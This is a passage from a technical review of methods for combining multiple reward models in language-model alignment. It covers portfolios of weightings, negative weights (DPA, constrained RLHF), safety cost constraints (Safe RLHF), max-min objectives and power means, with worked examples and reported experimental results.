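The researchers compared PALM with portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights, and measured the worst loss over a set of test weights. PALM's worst relative loss was lower than the baselines' or about the same in every case, but its worst absolute loss was higher in a few cases with very small portfolios. The comparison somewhat favours PALM, because it obtains more policies than it keeps, while the baselines keep every policy they obtain. However, a variant that used the same search with an evenly spaced grid generally did worse with a similar number of runs, so PALM's choice of grid does seem to help.

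The researchers built the HelpSteer portfolio on four rewards, and it performed only moderately worse when they tested it on weightings of all 19. Many of the 19 overlap, and the researchers had picked the four for their low redundancy.

An example from the safety task shows how evenly spaced weights can produce a nearly redundant policy. For a prompt about whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gave almost the same response as putting all the weight on safety. PALM's weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 gave a response that differed from those at both extremes.

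The guarantee is relative to what the training method achieves, so if training falls short of the true optimum, that error adds to the portfolio's. The experiments also score policies with the reward models themselves, so they do not test whether users would find a suitable policy in the set.

### Whether a weighted sum is only a single reward again

Since training on a weighted sum is ordinary reinforcement learning on $r_w$, a single reward model that learned $r_w$ directly would lead to the same policy. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, agrees that this is true in theory but argues that the separate components are easier to specify and learn.

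A rater comparing two responses on both helpfulness and brevity may reasonably decline to choose when one is more helpful and the other is shorter. Many pipelines discard such pairs. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) instead treat "incomparable" as an informative answer, alongside preferring either response and being indifferent. They require a rater model in which "incomparable" is the most likely answer when each response is far better on a different objective, and indifference is the most likely when the two are equal on every objective. They prove that, with two or more objectives, no such model has a loss that is convex in the differences between the responses.

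The difficulty arises because "A and B are incomparable" means the same as "B and A are incomparable". The loss for an answer of "incomparable" therefore has to be low when A is much more helpful and B much shorter, low again when the roles are reversed, and higher in between, where the responses are equal. No convex function has this shape. Asking raters about one quality at a time avoids the problem, because each answer is then an ordinary preference and each reward model keeps its convex logistic loss. However, somebody then has to choose the weights, because the raters' answers no longer contain them.

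Williams tested the idea by having GPT-3.5-Turbo compare pairs of responses on twelve principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness. Williams then trained a preference model for each principle and used logistic regression on human preferences to set the weights for the linear combination. The combined models predicted human choices in a test set more accurately than a single preference model trained on general principles. A combination of GPT-2-medium models slightly outperformed a single model based on Llama-2-7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters. Crowdworkers also preferred, by a large margin, the Llama-2-7B chat model trained on the combined reward.

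The gain probably comes from splitting up the judgment. The regression also used human labels that the single model never saw, but rules without fitted weights, such as taking the median score, did about equally well. The separate models also let a developer change one weight without collecting new feedback or retraining any preference model. All the models in the study were small, and when GPT-4-Turbo judged the results, the advantage over the single-reward baseline shrank as model size grew. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain would remain for the much larger models that developers train today.

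## The case for allowing negative weights

Simplex weights are enough to reach every point on the Pareto front only if the developer wants more of every reward. That is a fair assumption for helpfulness, but people disagree about length. HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses, has human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last two describe a response more than they grade it, since an expert may want a more complex answer than a beginner does.

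*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three users. One prefers concise answers and so ranks two of the responses in the opposite order from the other two users. When helpfulness and verbosity have separate scores, matching that user's preference requires a negative weight on verbosity.

### Why a weight of zero is not neutral

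Even with a weight of zero on verbosity, training makes answers longer if the other rewards are higher for long answers. In the running example, the reference policy has an expected verbosity of 0.8. Training on helpfulness alone with $\beta = 1$ raises it to 1.393, and adding a positive weight on verbosity raises it further.

To hold verbosity at 0.8, the developer needs a weight of about −0.62 on verbosity alongside the weight of 1 on helpfulness. The optimal policy then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.507, 0.400 and 0.093. Its expected helpfulness is 1.307, still above the reference policy's 1.2. A larger $\beta$ would also bring verbosity back towards 0.8, but it would lower helpfulness towards 1.2.

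Real reward models show the same overlap. Wang and colleagues note that helpfulness and verbosity scores are positively correlated, so training for one tends to increase the other. They cite Yuan and colleagues, who found that a model's average output grew to 2.5 times its original length over repeated rounds of DPO.

One objection is that negative weights are only a matter of labelling. A developer who wants short answers can define a brevity reward as the negative of verbosity and give it a positive weight. This is correct, and it works for any set of signed weights. The developer can list every reward twice, once as it is and once with its sign flipped, then put each positive weight on the original and the absolute value of each negative weight on the flipped copy. The new weights are all non-negative, and dividing them by their sum gives simplex weights, with a matching change in $\beta$.

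The practical question is whether a reward may ever count against a response, either through a negative weight or through a flipped sign on the reward itself. Flipping the sign once is enough when all users want the reward to count in the same direction. When users differ, the developer needs both the original reward and its negative, and methods built for simplex weights then need more resources. At the settings used earlier, adding brevity as a third reward raises the worst-case bound on the size of a PALM portfolio about 400-fold.

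### Rewards that only a difference can express

Developers often want to reward a quality for which they have no reward model. Suppose a developer wants to reward help without extra length, and would score responses A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0. The two existing reward models score them 1, 2 and 0 for helpfulness and 0, 2 and 0 for verbosity. With non-negative weights $a$ and $b$, A scores $a$ and B scores $2a + 2b$, so B never ranks below A. Subtracting verbosity from helpfulness gives the desired scores of 1, 0 and 0.

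With non-negative weights, a weighted sum can produce only some linear combinations of the component rewards. Allowing negative weights makes the rest possible, including differences between rewards.

Requiring non-negative weights also matters when a developer fits the weights to people's overall preferences. Suppose raters compare each pair of responses A, B and C equally often. They prefer A to B 73% of the time and A to C 73% of the time, and they split evenly between B and C. Logistic regression on the two scores then gives weights of 1 and −1, which reproduce all three percentages. With non-negative weights, the best fit sets both to zero and predicts 50% for every pair. A positive weight on helpfulness would improve the prediction for A against C but worsen the other two predictions by at least as much in total.

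A regression can give a reward model a negative weight even if people don't dislike the quality it measures. If two reward models measure nearly the same thing, one may get a large positive weight and the other a large negative weight, because the data hardly determine how to divide the weight between them. The difference between two such rewards may also consist mostly of their errors, which can add up while the useful signal partly cancels.

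### Directional Preference Alignment

Wang and colleagues built negative weights into a training method, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), which starts with a reward model that scores several attributes at once. They added a layer with ten outputs to Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it to predict ratings from HelpSteer, where people rated about 37,000 responses, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. They rescaled all the ratings to a 0–100 scale, averaged four of the UltraFeedback attributes into one helpfulness score, and took verbosity from HelpSteer. Since this reward model learns from ratings instead of comparisons, the rating scale fixes its zero point.

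DPA represents a user's preference as a unit vector, a list of weights whose squares sum to one. The weights can be negative, as in 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. Suppose one response scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a second scores 60 and 40. Their weighted scores are 56 − 36 = 20 and 48 − 24 = 24, so the second response ranks higher even though it scores lower for helpfulness.

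Training alternates between sampling and fine-tuning:

1. For each prompt, the researchers drew five random directions and had the current model write 16 responses for each. The system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's message, stated the weights.
2. The reward model scored the responses, and the researchers kept the one with the highest weighted score for each direction. This step is known as rejection sampling.
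3. They fine-tuned a model on the winners, with the direction still in the system prompt, so that it learned to connect the weights with the kind of response that scores well under them.

They repeated this for four rounds. Each round started from the same supervised checkpoint and used prompts that the sampling model had not been trained on. About 15% of the fine-tuning data came from the original UltraFeedback responses, to limit forgetting. The first round needed a model that could already vary its helpfulness and verbosity on request, so they trained one with SteerLM, an earlier method.

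SteerLM conditions the model on target scores instead of weights. A user might ask it for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with very high helpfulness and very low verbosity, which may be impossible to write. Weights avoid this problem because one of the responses the model can write always has the highest weighted sum.

The researchers drew the training directions evenly between 0° and −45°. At 0°, only helpfulness has weight, and at −45°, helpfulness and verbosity have equal and opposite weights. The verbosity weight was therefore never positive. The researchers considered a positive verbosity weight unnecessary because training for helpfulness already lengthens answers.

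On 2,000 validation prompts, the DPA models achieved better combinations of helpfulness and verbosity than the supervised model, the SteerLM model and Zephyr-β, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO. Each round of training also improved on the one before. But these scores came from the same reward model used to select responses during training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares responses to 805 prompts with its own, DPA beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo have different preferences. These 2024 results on a small model show that a single model can learn to follow a range of negative weights, but not how well much larger models would do so.

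DPA also has no explicit KL term. It optimises by selecting from the 16 samples, so a response's chance of winning is at most 16 times its probability under the sampling model. The distribution of winners therefore has a KL divergence from the sampling model of at most $\log 16 \approx 2.77$, however large the weights are. Multiplying both weights by 10 wouldn't change the ranking, but in the KL-regularised objective it would be equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by 10. DPA's results are thus evidence that negative weights are useful for ranking samples, but they don't test what happens to the tilted policy.

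### Directions outside the training range

A user of a DPA model can enter any direction, including ones not used in training. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, tested eight directions between 10° and 45°. All eight put a positive weight on verbosity, so they lie on the opposite side of zero from DPA's training range.

Their method, Robust Preference Selection (RPS), changes only how the model is used after training. The baseline generates five responses in the target direction and keeps the one with the highest weighted score. RPS generates one response in each of five directions within 30° of the target, then uses the target weights to choose among them. Both methods generate and score five responses, so they use about the same amount of compute. GPT-4o-mini judged which of the two chosen responses better matched the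 stated weights. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that RPS won, for the DPA model and for two models that had no training on directions.

| Model | UltraFeedback, 10° | UltraFeedback, 45° | HelpSteer2, 10° | HelpSteer2, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA (Mistral-7B) | 55.1 | 69.1 | 54.9 | 68.8 |
| DPO (Zephyr-β) | 51.5 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| Supervised only (Mistral-7B-Instruct) | 51.8 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 94.3 |

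According to Mao and colleagues, the rise for the DPA model occurs because the model gets worse as the target moves away from its training range, which makes responses from nearby, better-learned directions more useful. They prove that RPS has a higher expected score than the baseline, but the proof assumes that the nearby directions produce better responses.

The experiments support this explanation only in part. The supervised model was not trained on a range of directions, so it has none to leave, yet it shows the largest rise on HelpSteer2. Using five different sets of weights may simply produce more varied candidates. The size of the effect also depends on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, RPS won 57.6% of comparisons for the DPA model at 45° on UltraFeedback, down from 69.1%. The pattern for the DPA model was clearer with human raters on HelpSteer2, who preferred RPS in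 50.6% of cases at 20° and 72.1% at 45°.

A win rate compares two ways of using the same model, so it doesn't measure how well the model follows the weights. Still, the results give developers a reason to choose the signs of the training weights carefully. A model trained only with negative weights on verbosity may handle positive ones poorly, and the reverse may also be true. If users are likely to want both, sampling both signs during training is safer.

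### Weights that change sign during training

In DPA, someone chooses the negative weight, but other training methods can produce one without anyone choosing it. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) observe that a reward model is a useful guide only up to a certain score, which they call the proxy point. Further increases make the output worse, so they train the policy to reach that score and stay there.

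In their version with equality constraints, the policy stays as close as possible to the reference while the expected value of each reward $r_i$ equals a target $\theta_i$. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add a multiplier $\xi_i$ for each constraint:

$$\max_\pi \min_\xi \; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_i \xi_i \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] - \theta_i\big).$$

For the policy, $\xi_i$ acts as the weight on reward $i$. Training updates the policy and the multipliers together, and with a step size $\eta$ the multiplier update is

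$$\xi_i \leftarrow \xi_i - \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] - \theta_i\big).$$

While the reward is below its target, the multiplier grows and pushes the reward up. Once the reward passes the target, the multiplier shrinks. If the reward stays above the target for long enough, the multiplier falls below zero and training starts to push the reward down.

In the running example, with a helpfulness weight of 1 and $\beta = 1$, the verbosity weight is negative when the target for expected verbosity is below 1.393, the level that training on helpfulness alone would produce. A target of 1.6 needs a verbosity weight of 0.28, a target of 1.2 needs −0.21, and a target of 0.8 needs −0.62. A developer who sets a target of 1.2 may have nothing against verbosity, since that target is higher than the reference policy's 0.8. The weight is negative because helpfulness pushes verbosity past the target.

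By contrast, an inequality constraint, which the next section discusses for safety, only requires the reward to be at least $\theta_i$, so the multiplier cannot go below zero. The multiplier drops to zero once the reward is high enough, and optimizing the other rewards can then raise this reward further above $\theta_i$.

Noise made the multipliers unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues limited their range. They passed the multipliers for inequality constraints through a sigmoid, which keeps them between 0 and 1, and those for equality constraints through a tanh, which keeps them between −1 and 1. Therefore, only the equality version can give a reward a negative weight.

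They tested both versions on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which wrote the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with the real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They first trained on each reward and fitted a surface to the results to find the best pair of targets. This pair differed from the targets found for each reward separately because the two rewards are correlated.

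Both versions scored higher than standard training with fixed weights, even though the researchers had picked those weights from ten trial runs. The equality version scored slightly higher than the inequality version, which overshot its target for intent. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that this overshoot may explain the gap. A negative multiplier allows training to push an excessive reward back down. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The equality version also held up better than fixed weights when training ran three times as long.

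The evidence for negative weights is thin, since the method that allows them only slightly outperformed the inequality version. The final scores also came from other automatic measures of text overlap and diversity, which the researchers chose because they fall when either reward goes too high. The method also needs some access to the true objective to set the targets. It can be used with learned reward models too. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes it as a baseline with a single reward model based on a language model.

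### Learned weights for mixing adapters

The most dramatic result for signed weights comes from mixing trained models instead of rewards. *AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) rewrites text in the style of a chosen author. It first trains adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model's parameters learned while the model itself stays fixed, for ten authors with plenty of text. For a new author with only 16 sample texts, it combines the adapters of the most similar authors, using a separate weight for each adapter in each layer. With four adapters and the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, there are 128 weights.

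Reinforcement learning set these weights. Its reward was the geometric mean of a score for matching the author's style and a score for preserving the meaning. The learned weights were mostly positive in the middle layers and mostly negative in the last eight. The researchers then repeated the training with simplex weights in every layer.

| Mixing weights | Adapters | Meaning score | Joint score | Author pairs with a joint score below 0.05 |
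|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 4 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0 of 100 |
| Simplex | 4 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 94 of 100 |
| Simplex | 3 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 78 of 100 |
| Simplex | 2 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 91 of 100 |

Thillainathan and colleagues conclude that the ability to suppress an adapter in some layers is essential. But their comparison changes two things at once. Simplex weights cannot be negative, and they must also sum to one, so every layer receives adapter changes with a total weight of one, even where no change would be best. Testing non-negative weights with no constraint on their sum would separate the two effects. The sum may matter, because when the researchers used a different search method, most layers ended up with weights near zero and the joint score was still 0.27.

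The simplex runs also failed to converge, so their scores understate what simplex weights can do. A single adapter scored about 0.17. Simplex weights could come close to this by putting nearly all the weight on one adapter in every layer, but the trained mixtures scored 0.05 or less.

These results provide little evidence about reward weights. With several rewards, requiring the weights to sum to one is not a real restriction, because $\beta$ can still set the overall strength. Adapter mixing has no such setting, and these runs used no KL penalty. The mixing weights also act on a model's parameters, whose effect on the output is not linear. The reward itself contained no negative weight. AuthorMix does support the broader idea that subtracting a trained component can help to build a behaviour that no component has alone. Subtraction can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, so a developer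 who uses it needs to test for that separately.

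## The case for constraints and non-linear combinations

A weighted sum fixes a rate of exchange between rewards. If harmlessness has weight $w_1$ and helpfulness has weight $w_2$, a response can make up for each lost point of harmlessness by gaining $w_1/w_2$ points of helpfulness, however harmful it already is. Raising $w_1$ increases the helpfulness needed, but a large enough gain still offsets any loss. A weighted sum therefore can't express a minimum standard, such as "harmless first, and then as helpful as possible".

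Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example with two responses. For each of two properties, they state the chance that a rater prefers the response to a fixed reference response. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of that chance equal the response's reward minus the reference response's reward. If the properties are harmlessness and helpfulness, the numbers are:

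| Response | Chance on harmlessness | Chance on helpfulness | Rewards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 and 2.20 | 4.39 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | −0.20 and 4.60 | 4.39 |

With equal weights the two responses tie, although raters find the lopsided one more harmful than the reference response 55% of the time.

More weight on harmlessness would break the tie, but then a needless refusal, which might have chances of 0.99 on harmlessness and 0.45 on helpfulness, would rank above the balanced response. The balanced response's rewards lie exactly halfway between those of the other two responses, so its weighted sum is always the average of theirs, and no choice of weights, positive or negative, ranks it first.

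### Setting a limit and letting training find the weight

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced the fixed weight with a limit on harm. They trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm, and aimed to maximise expected helpfulness while keeping $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every response.

Comparisons alone leave the cost model's zero point arbitrary, but a limit at zero requires that point to separate safe responses from harmful ones. Raters therefore also labelled each response safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm. The cost model's loss includes an added term, $-\log \sigma(s\, C(x,y))$, with $s = 1$ for harmful responses and $s = -1$ for safe ones. This term pushes the cost of harmful responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it.

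Guaranteeing the limit for every possible response is difficult with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. With the KL penalty written out, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le \tau.$$

They solved it by training on $R - \lambda C$. They adjusted the multiplier $\lambda$ during training, much as in the equality-target method of the previous section, but never let it fall below zero. Harm thus gets a negative weight whose size depends on how far the model is from the limit.

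In the running example, a limit of 1.2 on average verbosity gives a multiplier of 0.21, the same penalty as an equality target. With a limit of 1.6, the multiplier settles at zero, whereas an equality target would push verbosity up to 1.6.

Limiting the average still allows compensation, but between responses. Response B has a verbosity of 2, yet the optimal policy gives it 40% of the time when average verbosity is limited to 0.8. Prohibiting any response with a verbosity above 1 would remove B and leave A and C with probabilities of 0.845 and 0.155, which would lower expected helpfulness from 1.307 to 0.845. Similarly, in Safe RLHF, two responses with a cost of −2 can offset one with a cost of 4, even on unrelated prompts.

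Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, for three rounds, with new data each time. On the evaluation prompts, raters judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Much of that drop may come from the new data, which included prompts that researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers.

A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 tests the multiplier more directly. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF, according to GPT-4's judgments.

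The limit is only as reliable as the cost model, which gave about 85% of test responses a cost with the correct sign in the second and third rounds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that respond to such weaknesses. HC-RLHF requires the model to satisfy the constraint with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average cost.

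### Keeping the multiplier from oscillating

Updating the policy and the multiplier together can make both circle around the solution without reaching it. In the simplest case, one player chooses $x$ to raise the product $xy$ while another chooses $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both take simultaneous gradient steps of size $\alpha$, each round multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, so they spiral outwards. Standard convergence results apply to the average over all rounds, but developers deploy the model from the last round.

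*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates the problem using two possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The constraint lets the model give the first response at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives it 30% of the time, so the reference policy is optimal. The correct multiplier is 1, which gives both responses the same combined score. With $\beta = 0.05$, the tilted policy gives the first response 76% of the time if the multiplier is 0.9, and 5% of the time if it is 1.1. Small errors in the multiplier cause large swings in the policy when the KL penalty is weak. In the paper's simulation of this case, standard updates kept oscillating.

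The paper's remedy is to anticipate the next gradient. In its experiments, the multiplier update uses $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ in place of the current gradient $g_t$, which assumes that the latest change in the gradient will continue. This dampens the circling. If the policy can be any distribution, the last round satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t)\big] + \|\lambda^* - \lambda_t\|^2 \;\le\; K \rho^{\,t-1}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1,$$

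where $\pi^*$ and $\lambda^*$ are the optimal policy and multipliers and $K$ is a constant. The remaining error shrinks at least geometrically.

The theorem assumes that some policy meets every constraint by some margin, that the rewards are bounded, and that the reference policy gives every response at least some minimum probability. For a neural network, the guarantee covers only a neighbourhood of the optimum. Its size depends on the errors in the updates and on the minimum probability, which is tiny for long responses.

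In tests on Alpaca-7B, the optimistic version met the safety limit, while the standard version became less safe by the end of training. The researchers deliberately chose large step sizes that destabilise the standard version, so the tests don't show how the two compare when the standard version is well tuned.

### Raising the lowest reward

A developer who doesn't know where to set a limit can instead push up whichever reward is lowest. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, describe a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, MaxMin-RLHF, which does this:

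$$\max_\pi \; \min_i \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each reward can stand for a quality or a group of users. At the exact optimum, no other policy has a higher minimum reward after subtracting the KL penalty.

The result depends on each reward's zero point. In the running example, helpfulness is never below 0 and brevity, scored as negative verbosity, is never above 0, so brevity is always the minimum and the method ignores helpfulness. The optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.611, 0.083 and 0.306, so nearly a third of the answers are useless.

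Wang, Gui and colleagues avoid this by subtracting $\beta \log Z_i(x)$ from each reward, where $Z_i$ is the normaliser of that reward's own tilted policy. Each reward then equals $\beta$ times that policy's log-ratio, and the maximum of its KL-regularised objective is zero. In the example, the probabilities become about 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15. Another common choice, subtracting each reward's lowest value, raises B's probability to 0.38. The choice of zero point therefore affects the trade-off, unlike in a weighted sum.

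They then turn the problem into a search for weights. The objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so a minimax theorem allows the two steps to swap places:

$$\max_\pi \min_i \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big) \;=\; \min_{w} \max_\pi \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_w] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big),$$

where $w$ ranges over simplex weights. The inner maximum is the average over prompts of $\beta \log Z_w(x)$, the value of the tilted policy for $r_w$. The max-min weights are the ones that make this value as small as possible. In the example they are 0.53 on helpfulness and 0.47 on brevity, and the two normalised objectives are equal at the optimum.

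MPO estimates these weights from samples and applies them to policies the developer has already trained. Wang, Gui and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and measured its win rate against the reference model with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. With $\beta = 0.5$, MPO's lowest win rate across the three qualities was 53.1%, against 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. With $\beta = 0.1$, the figures were 46.3% and 44.6%, both below 50%, so each method did worse than the reference model on its weakest quality. MaxMin-RLHF also used different reward signals and a different training algorithm, so the gap is hard to attribute to the weights.

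Maximising the minimum reward means accepting any loss on the other rewards, as long as they stay above the lowest one, for even a tiny gain on the lowest. A single badly fitted reward model can therefore determine the whole result.

### Rewards that level off

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues keep the sum but change what goes into it. They pass each reward through a log-sigmoid function before adding:

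$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of a response that counts as good enough on property $i$.

The formula follows from a different goal, which is to sample from the reference policy but keep only good responses. By Bayes' rule, the target distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ times the probability that $y$ is good. The tilted policy with $\beta = 1$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{u}$, so $u$ must be the logarithm of that probability. If "good" means that a rater would prefer $y$ to the good-enough response, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability as $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$. Adding the logarithms for several properties multiplies the probabilities, which gives the probability that the response is good on all of them. Other values of $\beta$ raise this probability to the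 power $1/\beta$.

In the opening example, the balanced response has a 0.81 chance of passing on both properties, and the lopsided one has a chance of about 0.45. With $\beta = 1$, training therefore multiplies the ratio of the balanced response's probability to the lopsided one's by 1.8, whereas training on the raw sum leaves that ratio unchanged.

Multiplying assumes that raters' judgments on the two properties are independent once the prompt and response are fixed. They may not be, for instance if some raters are strict about everything. Dependence makes little difference in this example, because the chance of passing both must lie between 0.80 and 0.90 for the balanced response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the lopsided one.

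The transformed reward is close to linear far below the good-enough response and flattens out above it. If two responses beat the good-enough response 99% and 99.9% of the time, raw rewards multiply the second one's relative probability by about 10, although a person would hardly notice the difference between the two. The transformed reward multiplies it by about 1.01.

A gain on one property can still offset a loss on the other, but only up to a limit. A response with chances of 0.5 and 0.9 ties with one that has chances of 1 and 0.45. Since no chance can exceed 1, no gain on the first property can offset a larger loss on the second. However, the rule sets no minimum for either property, so a response that is poor on one still beats a response that is worse overall.

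The method needs a good-enough response for each property. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they drew 64 responses to each prompt and estimated the 85th percentile of their rewards. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with each sum at several strengths of the KL penalty. At every strength, the transformed sum produced larger gains in being both helpful and harmless, as judged by a separate model. Levelling off also reduced over-optimisation when they trained on a single reward, so some of the gain may not come from how the rewards combine.

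### Power means and a sequence of weighted sums

Power means run from the weighted sum at one end to the minimum at the other:

$$M_p(r) = \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

with simplex weights $\alpha_i$ and non-negative rewards. At $p = 1$ this is the weighted sum. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes a weighted geometric mean, and as $p$ goes to $-\infty$ it becomes the minimum. With equal weights, scores of 8 and 2 have a mean of 5 at $p = 1$, 4.5 at $p = 0.5$, 4 at $p = 0$, 3.2 at $p = -1$ and 2 at the minimum. Scores of 5 and 5 always have a mean of 5.

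Lower values of $p$ favour balanced scores, but only negative values limit how much a high score can make up for a low one. At $p = -1$, if one score is 2, the mean stays below 4 however high the other score is. At $p = 0.5$, a large enough gain on one reward can still offset any loss on the other.

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) study a similar rule that also accepts negative rewards, the soft minimum $-\tau \log \sum_i \alpha_i e^{-r_i/\tau}$. It approaches the average for large $\tau$ and the minimum for small $\tau$. They use it to combine several estimates of one uncertain reward, where a low estimate is a sign that the others may be wrong. When the scores measure different qualities, a low score may be accurate, so their argument for caution doesn't carry over directly.

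Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, show how to optimise a power mean by solving only weighted sums. They apply the mean to the policy's expected rewards, each minus the KL penalty, and set a target $c$. The target set contains every list of values whose power mean is at least $c$. Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the optimal policy for the current weights.
2. Average its expected rewards with those from earlier rounds.
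3. Find the nearest point in the target set, and use the direction from the average to that point, rescaled to sum to one, as the next weights.

A reward far below the target therefore gets more weight in the next round. The final policy picks one of the rounds at random for each response.

Suppose the target in the running example is a value of at least 1.2 on both helpfulness and brevity, which is the $p = -\infty$ case. Brevity is scored as 2 minus verbosity so that no score is negative. With equal starting weights and exact optima, the weights on helpfulness in the first six rounds are 0.5, 1, 0, 0.64, 0.55 and 0.61. They alternate below and above 0.58, the weight that maximises the lower of the two values.

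Xiong and Singh measure regret as how much further the final policy is from the target set than the best possible policy. For rewards that are linear in $m$ known features, with $d$ rewards, $n$ comparisons for each and $T$ rounds, the offline regret is at most of order

$$K\, d^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} \;+\; B \sqrt{\frac{d}{T}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $B$ bounds the rewards, and $K$ grows when the comparisons cover the features poorly. The first term comes from errors in the fitted rewards and the second from stopping after $T$ rounds. Four times as many rounds halve the second term but leave the first unchanged. When the model collects comparisons as it learns, the regret falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$, with a constant that can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. The same approach handles several groups of users with their own weights and values of $p$, by aiming for the overlap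 of their target sets.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B with seven rounds. At $p = 0.5$, Xiong and Singh's method ended closer to the target than two weighted-sum baselines in nine of ten comparisons, though three of the ten were nearly ties. Those baselines used the fixed weights $\alpha_i$ and were not aimed at the target. The results against MaxMin-RLHF were mixed. Xiong and Singh's method had a higher minimum for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135) but a lower one for harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146). Training directly on the power mean did poorly in most cases, perhaps because the researchers had to replace negative rewards with zero, which leaves no gradient.

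### The reply that every optimum has its weights

Defenders of the weighted sum can point out that all these methods find weights in the end. The argument extends the convexity result from the second section. Let $F$ be a smooth, concave function that increases with each KL-regularised objective $J_i$, and let $\pi^\circ$ be the policy that maximises $F(J_1, \dots, J_d)$. Within the convex set of attainable values described there, no move can increase $F$ to first order, so $\pi^\circ$ also maximises $\sum_i w_i J_i$ with

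$$w_i \;\propto\; \frac{\partial F}{\partial J_i} \quad \text{evaluated at } \pi^\circ.$$

When $\beta > 0$, only one policy maximises that weighted sum, so a developer who knew the weights could have trained on the sum from the start. For a power mean with equal $\alpha_i$, $p = 0.5$ and optimal values of 8 and 2, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3 respectively. For a limit on an average, the weight is the final Lagrange multiplier. For the max-min rule, the weights come from the minimax theorem.

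On this view, the dispute is about whether the developer or the training process sets the weights. With a weighted sum, the developer chooses the weights before training and finds out afterwards what standard they produce. A constraint lets the developer choose the standard instead, and the training process determines the weights.

Standards are often easier to state than weights, and they don't have to change when the reward models do. In the running example, a limit of 1.2 on verbosity requires a multiplier of 0.21. If a new helpfulness model doubles all its scores, the multiplier has to rise to 0.76 to keep the same limit. A constrained method raises it automatically, while a fixed weight of 0.21 would let verbosity rise well above 1.2.

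Fitting the weights to human preferences lets the raters determine them. When Williams did this for a set of principles, only the preference model for sycophancy received a negative weight, because the responses that people preferred were more sycophantic.

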